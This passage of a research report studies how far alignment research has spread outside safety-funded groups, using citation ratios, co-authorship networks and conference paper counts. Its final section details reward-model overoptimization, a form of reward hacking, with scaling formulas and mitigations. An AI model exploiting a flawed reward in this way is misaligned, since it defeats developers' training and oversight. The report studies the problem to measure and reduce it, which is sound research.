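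One alternative is to measure how central a cited work is to a paper, regardless of why it was cited. *MasterSet* (2026) does this for AI papers in part by counting how often the text cites each source, which requires no judgment. A work cited in the introduction, method, experiments and discussion is unlikely to be a passing mention. A language model also scores each cited work from 1 (general background) to 5 (direct overlap in task and method). On 510 citations that AI researchers had labelled, the model disagreed with the researchers no more than they disagreed with one another. But a high score requires only overlap, so a rival method that the citing paper never used could score 5.

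Judging which sources a paper depended on is harder still. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), two models agreed closely with people on which sections of a paper mattered most, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.80. They agreed much less on the four most important references. By the lenient measure of sharing at least one of the four, the models matched people in 90% and 84% of cases.

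For a study of three ideas, it makes sense to have a program set aside the obvious background citations and have people read the rest. The readers also need to check a sample of what the program set aside, because otherwise no one would notice if it had discarded a citation that uses one of the ideas.

### The preference ratio

Once a coder has decided which citations count, the number still depends on how many papers each group writes and how many there are to cite. The preference ratio corrects for both:

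preference ratio = (share of a group's citations that go to a set of papers) ÷ (that set's share of all citable papers)

A ratio of 1 means that the group cites the set as often as expected from its size, and a ratio of 2 means twice as often.

Here is an example with invented numbers. There are 10,000 citable papers, of which 400 (4%) are about alignment.

| | Linked papers | Other-funded papers |
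|---|---|---|
| Citations they make | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Citations to the alignment set | 600 | 600 |
| Share of their citations | 12% | 3% |
| Preference ratio | 12 ÷ 4 = 3 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |

Linked papers cite alignment research at three times the expected rate, while other-funded papers cite it at three quarters of the expected rate. The raw counts are identical for the two groups, so comparing only those would suggest that both use alignment research equally.

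The ratio also distinguishes growth in the number of alignment papers from growth in outsiders' preference for citing them. Suppose that a few years later alignment papers make up 8% of the citable total and receive 5% of the other-funded papers' 20,000 citations. That is 1,000 citations, up from 600, but the ratio has fallen from 0.75 to about 0.63 because alignment papers' share of the citable total grew faster than their share of the citations.

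The result depends heavily on which papers count as citable. Most of the 10,000 might be about computer vision or robotics, and a group that works on chatbots would seldom cite those, whatever it thought of alignment. Suppose that 2,000 of the papers are about language models, including all 400 on alignment, so alignment makes up 20% of this smaller pool. If linked papers cite the pool 2,400 times, and 600 of those citations are to alignment papers, their ratio is 25 ÷ 20, or 1.25. If other-funded papers cite it 4,000 times, with 15% of the citations going to alignment papers, their ratio is 15 ÷ 20, which is still 0.75. Most of the linked papers' apparent preference for alignment was a preference for language models. The smaller pool gives a fairer comparison, but someone has to choose its boundary, so it is best to report the ratio for more than one boundary.

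Undetected ties also distort the ratio. The 0.75 for other-funded papers could be an average of independent groups, with a ratio of only 0.5, and grantees whose ties the coder missed. If those grantees made 10% of the citations and had the same ratio as the linked papers, 3, the average would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75. A modest number of missed fellowships would therefore make outsiders look 50% more interested than they are.

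Authors cite their own earlier papers, so a coder needs to remove self-citations before comparing groups. One very popular paper can also supply most of a set's citations, and then the ratio describes that paper and not the idea. Recalculating the ratio without the most cited paper shows how much it depends on that paper.

### What the Göttingen team found about industry money

The closest published calculation concerns company funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, by Gnewuch and colleagues, introduces a Citation Preference Ratio, which divides the number of citations a class of papers received by the number expected from the size of the class. The three classes are papers with industry funding, papers with public or non-profit funding, and papers with no recorded funding.

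This version pools the citations of all AI papers, so it shows whether the field as a whole favours industry-funded work but not which groups favour it. The ratio for industry-funded papers rose from 2019, and by 2021 AI papers cited them more than their share of papers would predict. The ratio for papers without recorded funding fell over the same period but stayed above the industry ratio until 2022.

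To measure who cites whom, the team used a difference instead of a ratio. They took the share of industry-funded papers' citations that goes to other industry-funded papers, and subtracted the share of each class's citations that goes to industry-funded papers, averaged over all three classes. The result was 2 percentage points. Including the industry-funded papers in that average shrinks the difference by a third, so industry-funded papers cite one another about 3 points more than the other two classes cite them on average.

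Gnewuch and colleagues' figures show that papers funded by the same kind of source tend to cite one another, whatever the source. They conclude that industry-funded research is increasingly insular, and their abstract describes it as citing "predominantly" other industry-funded papers, but they call the degree of insularity moderate, and the other two classes favoured themselves more than industry-funded papers did. Industry-funded papers did receive the lowest scores of the three classes in citations from outside their own class. If safety-linked papers cited one another 3 points more than others did, that would be about the same as this study found for industry, and it would not show that alignment research is unusually closed.

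Funded papers were also cited more. The median was 86 citations for industry-funded papers, 44 for papers with other funding, and 10 for papers without recorded funding. The team reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, which it interprets as funding explaining 13.3% of the variation. The share explained is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives less than 2%. Either way, most of the variation has other causes. The medians also don't separate the effect of money from funders' tendency to choose people who were already well known.

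### Co-authorship as an alternative

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) addresses a related question, how much researchers in AI safety and AI ethics (which covers issues such as bias, fairness and accountability) work together, and measures this by co-authorship rather than citations. Roytburg and Miller argue that co-authorship is the most direct evidence of collaboration, since people who write a paper together have engaged fully with one another's research. AI papers also have many authors, which gives plenty of links to study. They consider citations a noisy and imperfect signal of how people received a work, and note that citations run in only one direction.

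The study began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. A search for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords reduced these to 11,831, and a language model then screened titles and abstracts and kept 6,442. Papers that matched only safety keywords were labelled pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords were labelled pure ethics, and the 609 that matched both were labelled mixed. The study classified authors in the same way from all their papers and dropped anyone with a single paper, which left 4,564 people.

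The main result is a homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join members of the same group, of 83.1%. If the pure safety and pure ethics authors had chosen co-authors without regard to group, the figure would be about 50%.

However, the 83.1% leaves out many authors. Roytburg and Miller also give figures for safety authors alone (73.5%) and ethics authors alone (68.2%), both lower than the combined figure. The three figures fit together exactly if the calculation covers only links between pure authors, who have worked on just one of the two subjects. For every link between a safety and an ethics author, there would be about 2.8 links between safety authors and 2.1 between ethics authors, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83.1%, would join authors of the same type. Pure authors do mostly collaborate with their own type, but 51% of the 4,564 authors have worked on both subjects, and links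 to them don't enter this calculation.

The other main finding is that a few people provide most of the links between the two communities. In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but their results table counts authors instead. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When they kept the same network and assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 86.4%, so nearly all of the concentration comes from some people having far more co-authors than others.

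Roytburg and Miller compare safety researchers with ethics researchers, not funded groups with unfunded ones. Their result can't support conclusions about funding, because a researcher's topic is weak evidence of who funds them.

*What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science doctoral students, maps the co-authors of 200 safety papers by sector. Universities dominate the centre of this network, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are more insular. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected group. The students considered using citations, but found them hard to weight fairly by age, and found friendly citations harder to identify than co-authors.

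As in funding studies, affiliations can mislead here, because fellows in safety training programmes may list the university where they are doing their doctorate. One of the students acknowledged this when a reader raised it. The 200 papers are also a canon chosen from reading lists and forums that people in the field recommend, so the map probably leaves out groups that use alignment ideas without belonging to the field.

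Co-authorship is most useful as a warning that a group may not have adopted an idea independently. If a university group writes about sparse autoencoders with someone from the laboratory that developed them, the co-author may have brought the idea, the code and the money. The evidence is more convincing when a group uses or extends an idea, cites its source, and has never written a paper with the people who originated it. A coder can find such cases only by combining citations, which identify the work the group drew on, with co-authorship records, which show whether it had help.

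Separate communities can also work on the same problems without citing each other or writing papers together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the text of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They note that when two fields keep apart, one may rediscover the other's concepts without citing them. However, they collected 1,397 of the safety papers from a list of safety organisations and individual researchers. This collection can describe what safety organisations work on, but it cannot show how far their ideas spread.

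### How ideas reach strangers

Research on other sciences suggests that an idea is more likely to survive if it reaches people outside its original circle. Cheng and colleagues used terms in the text of journal articles to identify ideas that first appeared between 1993 and 2016. They recorded who used each term and which other concepts appeared with it, then modelled which conditions were associated with wider later use.

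Ideas became core concepts of science when they reached large networks of unrelated authors, were used consistently, were associated with other prominent ideas, and fitted existing research traditions. These conditions mattered more later in an idea's life, so an early burst of use among friends and colleagues would not be a good guide to an alignment idea's future. Use by strangers five years later would be more informative.

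Specification gaming may have trouble meeting the consistency condition because it goes by several names. Reward-model overoptimization should benefit from its link to prominent ideas, since training on human feedback became prominent along with chatbots. Both are guesses, because the study found associations across all of science and used data from journal articles, not conference papers.

Tracing terms can find some uses of an idea that citations miss, since an author who no longer cites the source may still use the idea's name. But it misses authors who use the idea under another name. A text may also mention a term without using the idea, so somebody still has to read the sentence.

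Uptake also depends on researchers' connections. Cheng and Weinberg (2025) found in *Marginalized and Overlooked?* that biomedical researchers underuse new ideas introduced by women, partly because women are less connected than men in research networks. If few unfunded groups use an alignment idea, the others may never have come across it. Safety donors pay for workshops and training programmes where people meet, so unfunded groups would lack those connections as well as the money.

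### Five thousand papers that cite the field from outside

One candidate list of outside users already exists as a by-product of a searchable database of AI safety papers, which a newcomer to the field built in 2026. The builder had Claude, Anthropic's language model, gather about 350 safety papers from its own searches and existing lists, then collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were safety papers, and after some additions the database holds close to 4,000.

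The builder wanted a reading list and had no use for the other 5,000 or so papers, but these are the more interesting group for a study of uptake. For example, a medical imaging laboratory might use sparse autoencoders to find out what its X-ray model has learned. Its paper might well cite three papers from the starting list, and Claude would be right to classify it as not about AI safety. If many of the 5,000 are like this, alignment ideas have spread far into ordinary research.

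Many of the 5,000 remaining papers probably aren't like this. A survey of language models may cite hundreds of works, including three from the list, and a paper that introduces a new chatbot may cite three in one sentence about training on human feedback. Claude also kept only the papers it was confident about, so some of the remaining ones may be safety papers that it found hard to judge. Nobody has checked the 5,000 for funding, and some surely come from safety grantees who were writing about something else.

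The list also misses groups that build on and cite only one alignment paper, because the threshold is three. The database's builder warns that the choice of the first 350 affects everything after it, and that blog posts and other work without a preprint are under-represented. At first the database had nothing from Distill, an online journal that published early interpretability work.

Even a perfect count of outside users would need a comparison, because AI research has grown so quickly that almost any subject now has more citing papers than it did in 2020. The preference ratio would provide that comparison if someone knew the size of the whole pool.

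A small sample would still be informative. Suppose two people read 200 of the 5,000 papers, chosen at random, and found that 20 used, extended or challenged an alignment idea. The true share would probably be between about 7% and 15%, or roughly 330 to 750 papers. Looking up the funding of those 20 would take an afternoon, although 20 is too few to estimate what share of all such papers each donor funded.

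### No study yet compares by safety funding

No published citation study appears to separate groups with philanthropic safety funding from groups without it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,178 safety and reliability papers by whether they come from five large AI companies or six American universities, but it doesn't show who funded the university papers. Researchers who counted some 2,300 safety papers at the main machine learning conferences suggest, as future work, checking whether papers linked to safety organisations cite independent ones. That would be useful, but adoption by outsiders would show up in independent papers citing those linked to safety organisations.

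Part of the reason may be the amount of work. Studies of safety funding have so far looked for ties in the safety papers, but a study of uptake has to look for ties in the far larger number of papers that cite them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out much of the field's technical agenda, has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar, according to a reader's comment on the students' network map. At three minutes for each funding statement, one person would need about 250 hours to check them all, not counting the time to read the citations and see what they were for.

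## Counts of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences

The figures given earlier for linked papers come from the AI Safety Research Tracker, a public database that a small team released in July 2026. The team used a language model to pick out the safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and search each one for a tie to a safety organisation or funder, which a model can do much faster than a person. The database is the most direct evidence so far on whether the growth in safety research comes from inside or outside the safety organisations and their donors.

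### How the Tracker finds safety papers

The team gave DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those from NeurIPS 2026, which came too late to include. The model put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to the paper.

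The model classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety papers. Their share grew about 25-fold:

| Year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

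The growth of the conferences explains little of the increase in safety papers. If safety papers had kept their 2019 share of accepted papers, the 2026 conferences would have accepted about 40 of them instead of 999. Most of the change came after 2023.

Interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 papers. It is followed by alignment training, or training models to behave as intended (457 papers); adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model (298); and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). Topics more specific to the safety community are rare, so they make up little of what outsiders have taken up. The model found 34 papers on scheming, nine on control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy system can do) and three on biological risk.

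### Which papers have a detected link

For the second pass, the team listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Software searched the first page and acknowledgments of each safety paper for these names. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or just a mention. It also identified the organisation that had probably led the work, choosing a company only if the company's own researchers had led the paper.

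The team could retrieve the full text of about 2,300 safety papers, and about 600 of them had a verified link. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had one. In 2026 it was 150 of 954. (The other 45 papers from 2026 had changed their titles before publication, so the team couldn't retrieve them.)

Linked papers increased from 5 to 150, and papers with no detected link increased from 4 to 804. Papers with no detected link therefore account for 800 of the 945 additional papers, or about 85%. If all 45 missing papers had a link, the share would still be 81%.

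The linked share fell from 56% in 2019 to 16% in 2026, but the size of this fall is uncertain because one paper more or less in 2019 would change that year's share by 11 percentage points. Comparing 2026 with all the earlier years combined is more reliable. If about 600 papers have a link and 150 of them are from 2026, about 450 are from 2019 to 2025, when the conferences accepted 1,329 safety papers. The linked share in 2026 was therefore roughly half the earlier average of about a third, although the number of linked papers kept rising.

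### Two different shares: 26% and 5%

About 26% of the safety papers have a link to something on the team's list, but only about 5% credit Open Philanthropy. These figures measure different things and are easy to confuse.

The 26% includes papers from the company laboratories mentioned earlier and from Anthropic (51 papers), although company money doesn't count as a funding tie. The list also includes Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, which the model classified as the leading organisation on 46 papers, some of which may have had only ordinary academic funding. The share that safety philanthropy paid for is therefore probably below 26%.

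The 5% figure, by contrast, can miss funding from safety donors, because it counts only the 120 papers whose acknowledgments credit Open Philanthropy. The next most common philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with ten papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with eight, so the three together account for at most 6%. But donors also support researchers through other organisations. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, led 48 of the papers, more than any other organisation on the list. A MATS fellow whose stipend came from a safety donor has a funding tie, even if the paper thanks only MATS. The published totals show only that safety philanthropy is involved in between 5% and 26% of the ties that the search could detect.

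The other 1,700 or so papers also include industry research, because a paper written entirely by employees of a company that isn't on the list counts as having no link. Many companies publish on safety in a broad sense. ETO's *AI safety*, a page of statistics from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, lists Microsoft on 326 articles from 2019 to 2024, IBM on 241, Amazon on 194 and Tencent on 162. A list of safety organisations might well leave out IBM and Tencent. The 85% is therefore growth from papers with no detected link to the safety field, and an unknown part of it comes from industry.

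### Correcting for missed ties

The team describes its count of links as a lower bound. A standard correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, requires the search's *sensitivity* and *specificity*. Sensitivity is the share of papers with a tie that the search links, and specificity is the share of papers without a tie that it leaves unlinked.

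The observed share of linked papers is made up of real ties that the search found and false positives, which are papers that it linked by mistake:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In 2026 the observed share was 150 out of 954, or 15.7%. If there are no false positives, specificity is 1 and the estimated true share is 15.7% divided by the sensitivity. That gives about 17% if the search finds 90% of ties and about 31% if it finds half of them. The table also shows the estimates if the search mistakenly links 2% or 5% of the papers that have no tie.

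| Share of ties found | No false positives | 2% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 16% | 13% |
| 70% | 22% | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 29% | 24% |
| 30% | 52% | 49% | 43% |

Even a small false positive rate matters, because most papers have no detected link and the rate applies to all of them. If 90% of links are detected, a false positive rate of 2% is enough to cancel the correction. The language model's check of each match should keep the rate low, though.

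The team estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations with organisations, which suggests that the top row is the right one. But that estimate doesn't cover ties not stated in a paper, such as a past fellowship or a grant to the whole laboratory. The search also covered only the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgments, so it could miss a thank-you to a mentor in an appendix.

Abdalla and Abdalla's study of company money gives a rough idea of how much lower the detection rate could be. A search that detected only grants and awards would have found 77 of the 125 professors with ties, or 62%. At that detection rate, about a quarter of the 2026 safety papers would have a tie. This is only an indication, because professors' careers differ from conference papers, but it suggests that the middle rows deserve as much attention as the top one.

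Most of the 2026 safety papers would have a tie only if the search found fewer than about 31% of the ties. That would be a poor search, but it is possible if we count every workshop and every hour of mentoring. Missed ties affect the finding about growth less. If the search found only half of the ties in 2026, 300 papers would have a tie and 654 would not, and papers without a tie would still account for roughly 69% of the growth since 2019.

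The formula doesn't measure whether detection got worse over time. New programmes and donors appear every year, and a handmade list may miss the newest ones, which would lower the linked share even if nothing else had changed. But to explain the whole fall between 2019–2025 and 2026, the search would have to be only about half as good at finding ties in 2026 as before. An ageing list could explain some of the fall, but it would be surprising if it explained all of it.

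### How much depends on what counts as safety

The linked share also depends on which papers the model classified as safety research. If many of them come from research that had little to do with the safety community to begin with, the outsiders who wrote them may not have adopted any alignment ideas.

Adversarial robustness was the largest subject in the safety class from 2020 to 2022. Much of this work is about image classifiers that make mistakes when somebody slightly alters a picture. Computer vision and security researchers had their own reasons to study this, so a university paper on the subject is weak evidence that an alignment idea has spread.

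The team hasn't broken the links down by subject, but removing the 298 robustness papers would raise the linked share from 26% to at most 30%, which assumes that none of them has a link. Also removing the papers on red-teaming and safeguards (filters and other protections around a model), which overlap with ordinary computer security, would raise it to at most about 40%. Most of the remaining papers would still have no detected link. The growth would also remain, because interpretability overtook robustness in 2023, before the largest increases.

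Two other counts use different definitions. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the Tracker's three, several language-processing conferences and three ethics conferences. Its definition of safety covers work on highly capable systems and puts the robustness of narrow vision models in a separate class. *Brainrot* (2026) instead searched for safety keywords in titles and abstracts at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the language-processing conferences.

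| Year | Tracker | Silva | *Brainrot* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% | |
| 2022 | 1.0% | | about 9% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% | |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% | |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% | about 12% |

The keyword search found much more safety research than the Tracker, but much less growth. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of papers it counted as safety research rose by a third, while the Tracker's share rose sixfold. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the largest topic in the keyword search was information hazards. Keywords can also match unrelated papers. As Silva points out, "alignment" can mean lining up two images, and "bias" can be statistical. Because the estimates differ so much, a researcher who reports how fast safety research has grown needs to state which definition they used.

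The Tracker and Silva both used DeepSeek models and sorted papers into four classes with nearly the same names. They could easily share the same errors, so their close match is limited evidence that either count is accurate.

Silva tested the labels with a model from a different family, Google's Gemma, which agreed with the DeepSeek model on whether to keep a paper as a safety or ethics paper in 98% of cases. One of the two researchers then read the papers on which the models disagreed at any stage, and sided with the original label in 96 of 131 cases. This check would have missed papers that both models got wrong.

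The models agreed less about how much a paper had to do with safety, with a kappa of only 0.46. Silva's first stage was deliberately broad and selected 3,172 safety papers. The second stage cut these to 2,182 by dropping papers in which safety was only a side issue. If the Tracker's model was as inclusive as Silva's first stage, several hundred of its 2,328 papers may be about safety only in passing. The growth would probably remain without them, since Silva's counts rose in much the same way with and without the dropped papers.

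### What titles and abstracts leave out

The Tracker's model read only titles and abstracts when it decided what was a safety paper. The count could be too high because authors who know that safety is in fashion may mention it in their abstracts. The count could also leave out papers that use alignment ideas, and these matter more for a study of uptake. For example, a group training a model to write code might stop early because its reward model has become unreliable. The group has used an alignment idea, but its abstract will be about writing code, so the Tracker's model will probably class the paper as general capabilities.

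The Tracker therefore measures how many researchers write papers about safety, not how many use alignment ideas. An outsider's safety paper might use no ideas from the alignment field, while a paper outside the safety class might depend on one. The second kind of paper is probably better evidence that the ideas are useful, but a count by subject leaves it out.

The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, and the team notes that much safety research appears only in these formats. Safety organisations rely on them heavily, so linked work is probably a larger share of all safety research than of conference papers. This omission is a problem for describing the whole field, but less so for judging whether mainstream researchers have become interested, since those researchers publish at the conferences.

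### A safety organisation paid for the count

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, supported the Tracker with a rapid grant. By the standard the team applied to other people's papers, the Tracker itself has a link to a safety organisation. Such an organisation has reasons to welcome evidence that its field is growing and that the growth now comes mostly from outsiders.

Comparing the Tracker with Silva's count is of limited help. Silva and Oduro are critics of the field who argue that AI safety has crowded out attention to racism. But their argument starts from the claim that safety has become dominant, so they too had a reason to find a lot of safety research.

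A better safeguard is that the team published its code, its classification prompt and the model's reasoning for each safety paper, so sceptics can reclassify a sample. This matters more for the search for links than for the yearly totals, because the 85% figure depends on that search and no comparable one seems to exist.

### Why Georgetown's count gives about 2%

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has counted safety research over a longer period and across a far larger literature. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, with 312% growth over the period, and puts safety at about 2% of all AI research. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reports about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022 and also puts the share at 2%.

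ETO has since updated its data to cover 2019–2024. Its tables don't give the new totals in full, but they can be estimated from each country's share. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, so there were about 56,000. Chinese authors contributed to 459,932 AI articles, or 25% of the total, so there were about 1.8 million. Safety articles were therefore about 3% of AI articles. ETO rounds its percentages, so the true share could be slightly higher or lower, but it is closer to 3% than to 2%.

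ETO's definition is much wider than the Tracker's. It covers research that helps AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. According to ETO, this usually includes robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, testing and evaluation, and alignment with human intentions. It usually excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and ETO says research on public policy is less likely to qualify. A paper on whether a car's camera still recognises pedestrians in snow would probably count.

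ETO's wider definition gives a lower share (3%) than the Tracker's narrower one (8.3%) mostly because the figures cover different years. The 8.3% is for 2026 alone, while ETO's 3% is an average for 2019 to 2024. For those same six years, the Tracker found 585 safety papers among 31,566, or 1.9%, which is lower than ETO's share.

The gap is modest because ETO counts nearly 60 times as many AI articles as the Tracker for those years, along with nearly 100 times as many safety articles. Many of the AI articles apply AI to other fields, where safety is seldom the main subject. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts research on AI in medicine alone at nearly 200,000 articles, or about a tenth of the total. Somebody could make safety look tiny or large by choosing to divide by all AI research or by this year's conference papers.

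ETO's classifier is also fairly rough. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff used titles and abstracts to label 2,806 articles as relevant to safety or not. When other Georgetown researchers labelled 256 of the same articles, they agreed with the staff 75% of the time. In testing, 73% of the articles the classifier marked as safety were in fact about safety, and it found 80% of all the safety articles. The staff had picked articles that were already likely to be about safety, so the classifier may perform differently on ordinary AI articles.

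ETO's figures also show faster growth outside the United States, the home of the largest safety donor. Between 2019 and 2024, safety articles with American authors increased by 66%, those with Chinese authors by 365% and those with Indian authors by 1,481%. ETO defines safety so widely that much of this growth could be in work on explainability or robustness that was not influenced by alignment research, so it may not show that alignment ideas are spreading without safety funding. For example, Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, and some of its 93 may well be about making pedestrian detection work in snow.

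## Following one idea: reward-model overoptimization

The Tracker can't show whether outsiders use any particular idea from the alignment field. That requires choosing an idea and reading the papers that build on it. Reward-model overoptimization is probably the easiest of the three test cases to follow, because much of the work on it goes back to one experiment.

### The experiment at OpenAI

Researchers who trained language models on human feedback had often noticed overoptimization, but measuring it was expensive because it required a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton, all then at OpenAI, avoided this expense by using a model in place of the human judges.

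They took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns) and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to judge 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

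They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged language model writes n answers to a question, and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers earn higher proxy scores. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

To measure how much optimisation had taken place, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original. It is zero if the two would give the same answers with the same probabilities, and it grows as they drift apart. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. Their formulas use its square root, d:

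gold score after best-of-n sampling = d(α − βd)

gold score after reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

The number α describes how quickly the gold score climbs, and β how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Each method has its own α and β, which also depend on the proxy's size and how much data it was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so overoptimization lowered the gold score less.

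Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had only seen results up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10, and the formula still fitted. That is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they already had. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the very start, because it implies an infinitely steep climb there.

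### Where the true score peaks

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β).

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 (both invented). The gold score then peaks at d = 2.5, where it is 1.25 standard deviations above the original model's average. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The score falls to 0.8 at d = 4 and returns to the original model's average at d = 5.

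For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β log d − β, so the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times d. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, with a gold score of about 1.8. The gain disappears at d = e^2.5, or about 12.

The formulas also explain why overoptimization can be hard to see. If a larger proxy cut the best-of-n β from 0.2 to 0.1, the peak would move to d = 5. Reaching it would require sampling about 200 billion answers to each question, so nobody would observe the predicted decline.

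### Why the idea is easy to trace

Later papers tend to reuse the name, the setup with a gold model and a proxy, and the graph of gold score against KL divergence, and some also reuse the formulas. A group that copies all of this has almost certainly read Gao and colleagues or someone who did, even if it doesn't cite them. A search has to cover the spellings "overoptimization", "over-optimization" and "overoptimisation".

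The set-up probably spread partly because it is inexpensive by the field's standards, since it needs no human raters and works with small models that anybody can download. For example, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, cited below, reproduced the rise and fall with a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters and a proxy of 1.3 billion.

The idea has also reached general reference works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, has a section on it with a sketch of the curve, credited to Gao and colleagues. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, presents their scaling laws as standard background. These are only mentions, but they make it likely that students now learn the idea without contact with the safety community.

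### What the follow-up papers found

OpenAI's models were closed, but Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and got similar curves. They also made it more realistic by mislabeling a quarter of the comparisons, since human raters often disagree at about that rate. Without this noise, they found overoptimization difficult to observe with best-of-n sampling. They stopped at 12,500 answers per question because sampling that many alone took about 700 hours on a high-end chip.

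As a remedy, they trained five proxies instead of one and handled disagreement cautiously, either by using the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Under best-of-n sampling, both methods removed the decline. Under reinforcement learning they only reduced it, and removing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single proxy, that penalty had to be 20 times larger and made the answers noticeably worse.

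In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers combine several rewards, as they increasingly do. They trained a small chatbot on two simple scores, one for similarity to a reference reply and one for matching its intent, and judged it by an average of other text-quality measures. Raising either score beyond a certain point made the chatbot worse. These points shifted when the two scores were considered together, so they couldn't be found correctly one score at a time. Training that aimed for the joint points and then held the scores there beat both ordinary training and training with targets 10% higher or lower.

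Moskovitz and colleagues used the 2022 work by Gao and colleagues more loosely than the ensembles paper did, because they had no gold reward model and fitted no formula. They took from it the idea that a reward stops being useful at a point one can measure.

Other researchers asked whether the problem would go away without a separate reward model. Methods such as direct preference optimization skip that model and train the chatbot directly on human comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on models of three sizes, using GPT-4 to judge quality. Performance still rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. When the limits on this movement were loose, the models performed best after only a quarter of the training data.

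They also fitted the reinforcement learning formula from 2022 to their results. Its error was half that of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a curve quadratic in d, which is essentially the shape of the best-of-n formula. Their data therefore support the hump that Gao and colleagues described, but don't show which of the two formulas is right.

Gao and colleagues had predicted the effect of periodically collecting fresh human judgments and retraining the reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. With the invented numbers above, a second round would add about 1.2, a third 0.7 and a fourth 0.5.

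*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF. With a single round, the gold score fell below its starting point once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after further rounds it stayed positive. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. The formula predicts shrinking gains, but only a separate test could show that the amounts match.

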